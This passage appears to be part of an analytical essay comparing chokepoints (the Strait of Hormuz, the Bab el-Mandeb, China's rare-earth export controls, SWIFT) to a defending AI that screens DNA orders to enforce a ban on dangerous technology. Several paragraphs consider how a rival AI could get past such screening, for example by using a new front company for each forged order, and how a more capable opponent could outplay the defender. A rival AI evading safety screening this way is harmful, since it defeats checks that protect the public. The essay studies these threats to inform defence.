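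Keeping the strait open has been expensive and dangerous. Oil prices were still about 30% above their prewar level, and attacks reached a monthly record of 37 in October. Ghaddar and Adomaitis report at least 147 damaging incidents and 26 deaths since the war began. Analysts quoted by Daily Sabah call the workarounds unsustainably expensive, but one of them, Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group, thinks the continuing oil exports have weakened Iran's leverage. Iran had lost most of its power to keep oil off the market after about seven months of war, though it could still damage ships after nine.

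### Denying a passage and controlling it

A side *denies* a passage by making it too dangerous to use. It *controls* the passage when it decides who may go through and others comply. In one week in August, 46% of recorded Hormuz crossings followed a route that Iran had set near its own coast, according to Gulf News' *Hormuz traffic holds 'steady'* (2026). Iran had something like control over those ships. Once the Americans could protect a lane on the other side, shipowners had a choice, and Iran went back to attacking vessels that did not comply.

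Controlling a strait is harder than denying it to others, because control requires cooperation while denial needs only occasional violence. To keep control, the holder has to tell one ship from another, keep its promises to those it lets through and stop anyone else from offering protection. Mines can close a channel without anyone deciding who may pass, but they are as dangerous to the holder's friends as to its enemies.

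The defending AI mostly needs control, since it has to approve harmless DNA orders and refuse dangerous ones. Refusing every order would be easier, and it could do that for a few days during an attack. If it kept refusing for months, hospitals and laboratories would demand an alternative, and their governments would probably provide one.

The two straits are also less encouraging for a weaker defender because the Houthis needed only an occasional success, while the navies opposing them had to protect nearly every ship. Before the attacks, about 75 ships a day used the Bab el-Mandeb, so more than 50,000 would normally have passed during the period of the 99 attacks. The Houthis attacked the equivalent of about one in 500. That was enough to deter many shipowners, who risked losing an expensive vessel and its crew.

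The AI that screens DNA orders is in the opposite situation, because it has to catch almost every dangerous order, while a rival whose order is refused can send another. To copy the Houthis' advantage, it would have to make failed attempts harmful to the attacker, for instance by having governments close any laboratory that submits a forged order. This would deter a company with a valuable business, but not an AI that could use a new front company for each attempt.

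### China's rare-earth controls

In April 2025, China answered American tariffs by requiring licences to export certain rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, phones and fighter jets. China was behind the United States in advanced chips and international financial influence, but it dominated the supply of rare earths. Euro2day's *Σαρωτικούς ελέγχους σε εξαγωγές σπάνιων γαιών επέβαλε η Κίνα*, a Greek report based partly on the *Financial Times*, puts China's share at about 70% of mining, 90% of processing and 93% of magnet making. American carmakers soon ran short, which helped persuade the American government to negotiate.

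China went further in October 2025, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, wherever they made the products. According to Castanet's *China outlines more controls on exports of rare earths and technology*, it wasn't clear how China would enforce this abroad. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later, before China had to enforce the October rules abroad, and China paused them for a year. Under the same deal, the United States halved a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and suspended its controls on affiliates of listed Chinese companies.

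China kept its leverage after that first deal. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that in November China extended the pause by only two months, while the two governments negotiated a longer agreement. China also suspended its controls on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026), a Chinese state media report. Short extensions let China threaten to restore the controls without suffering the drawbacks of using them.

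Work on substitutes began quickly but will take years. In July 2025, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. After China held back rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian supplier, recycling and designs that used less of the metals. Its dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade or so. The holder of a scarce material can therefore keep its leverage long after the customer starts looking for alternatives, particularly if it sells enough to keep competitors' prices low.

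### Why some chokepoints last longer than others

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a theory of when a position in the world economy gives a state power over others. It begins with *hubs*, the few companies or institutions through which most exchanges pass. Its main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers.

1. Hubs grow because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and because a service is often more useful when more people use it.
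2. Once a hub exists, leaving it alone is costly. A bank gains little from a better messaging service if other banks don't use it.
3. A state with legal authority over the hub can order it to hand over information or cut off a user.
4. The state also needs institutions that can give such orders and make them stick.

Farrell and Newman call using a hub to watch others the *panopticon effect*, after a prison design in which one guard can observe every cell. Using a hub to cut others off is the *chokepoint effect*. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT if they agreed. The United States also used its internet hubs for surveillance, but controlling them was not enough to cut other states off, because it lacked the institutions to make its companies do so.

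Farrell and Newman expect such positions to be "enduring, but not immutable". Users stay as long as staying costs them less than leaving. Suppose a bank saves $100 million a year by using a hub. If it sees a 5% chance each year that the holder will cut it off, at a loss of $1 billion, its expected loss is $50 million and it should stay. If repeated threats raise the chance to 20%, the expected loss is $200 million and it should leave. Each use of a chokepoint can therefore shorten its life. For example, China rethought its reliance on foreign chips after the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from US supply chains in 2018. Farrell and Newman think a holder's allies may be a greater danger to it than its enemies, since allies are more likely to control hubs of their own or be able to build them.

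The theory fits the recent cases unevenly. Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019 that the oil market has no single point of control because it has many sellers. The shock of March 2026 showed that a strait can still matter a great deal for a while, but the later recovery fits their view better. Rare earths have concentrated suppliers, but their buyers depend little on one another's choices. A carmaker can switch to an Australian magnet without waiting for other carmakers, so only cost and the time it takes to build factories hold it back.

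Users might have even less reason to stay in a system that screens DNA orders, because the screening is a burden on them. Its makers could add benefits, such as quick customs clearance or insurance for approved shipments, so that suppliers would have a reason to stay even when a rival offered them a way out.

Farrell and Newman's main examples also concern the United States, which held the hubs but was also the strongest state. They argue that the power of holding a hub differs from market size or military strength, but their cases don't show that a weak holder could use it against a strong opponent, which might simply seize the hub.

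### When the stronger side will not bargain

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. China used its position in rare earths this way, winning concessions by agreeing to let the materials through. Both governments wanted trade to continue.

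The AI enforcing a ban can't trade in the same way. If it offers a rival one exemption in return for leaving the rest of the ban alone, the ban has already failed. The AI's supporters could still offer the rival something else, such as permission to buy more chips for medical research. That would work only if the rival wanted the chips more than the banned technology and couldn't get them another way.

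Without a bargain, the holder has to outlast the other side's willingness to keep trying. Iran has been in this position since the June agreement failed. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) reports that in September the two sides discussed lifting both blockades in stages, but neither wanted to give up its leverage first. By early December, Iran was demanding that Washington meet seven conditions before the strait reopened. Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) lists them. Trump, meanwhile, was telling reporters that he no longer needed an agreement.

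Meanwhile, the American blockade was depleting the resources Iran needed to hold out. Iran's stored oil had run out, and Daily Sabah expected its oil revenue to reach zero as soon as mid-December. Consumer prices in October were 88.7% higher than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Iran responded by threatening to stop all oil exports from the Gulf. It may still get a deal, but the position that could force a bargain in June looked much less useful once its opponent had found other routes and could wait.

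Earlier Byzantine emperors had paid some attackers to leave Constantinople, but in the city's last siege Mehmed wanted the city itself. He offered to spare the inhabitants if they surrendered, but no agreement could have left the walls in Byzantine hands. An attacker whose goal is the banned technology is more like Mehmed than like a government negotiating over tariffs.

### Famous sieges are not a sample

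We can't use these cases to estimate how often weaker holders succeed. People remember sieges that were dramatic or changed history, and the ones here also illustrate different ways of losing a position. Many weak garrisons surrendered without a fight and left little record, and many others were never attacked because their walls looked too strong.

The second omission can badly distort the record. Suppose 20 rulers consider attacking a fortress, 19 decide against it because of the fortress, and the last one attacks and wins. A list of sieges would show that the fortress failed every time, although it had deterred 19 of 20 possible attackers. The conflicts over the two straits are still going on, so we don't know how long either position will last.

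As with the guerrilla wars discussed earlier, the most important limit of the comparison with AI is that the people on both sides were roughly equal in intelligence in every case. Some of the weaker side's protection would remain against a much cleverer opponent, which would still need time to build a pipeline or sail around Africa. But the weaker side also had to decide when to threaten, whom to exempt and what to offer, and a more capable opponent could outplay it in those decisions.

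Even in the Spanish conquests, the two sides differed more in weapons and experience than in intelligence. During the final siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs understood Spanish tactics well enough to devise countermeasures within weeks. They drove stakes into the lake bed to trap Spanish boats and lured soldiers into gaps in the causeways, but they still lost.
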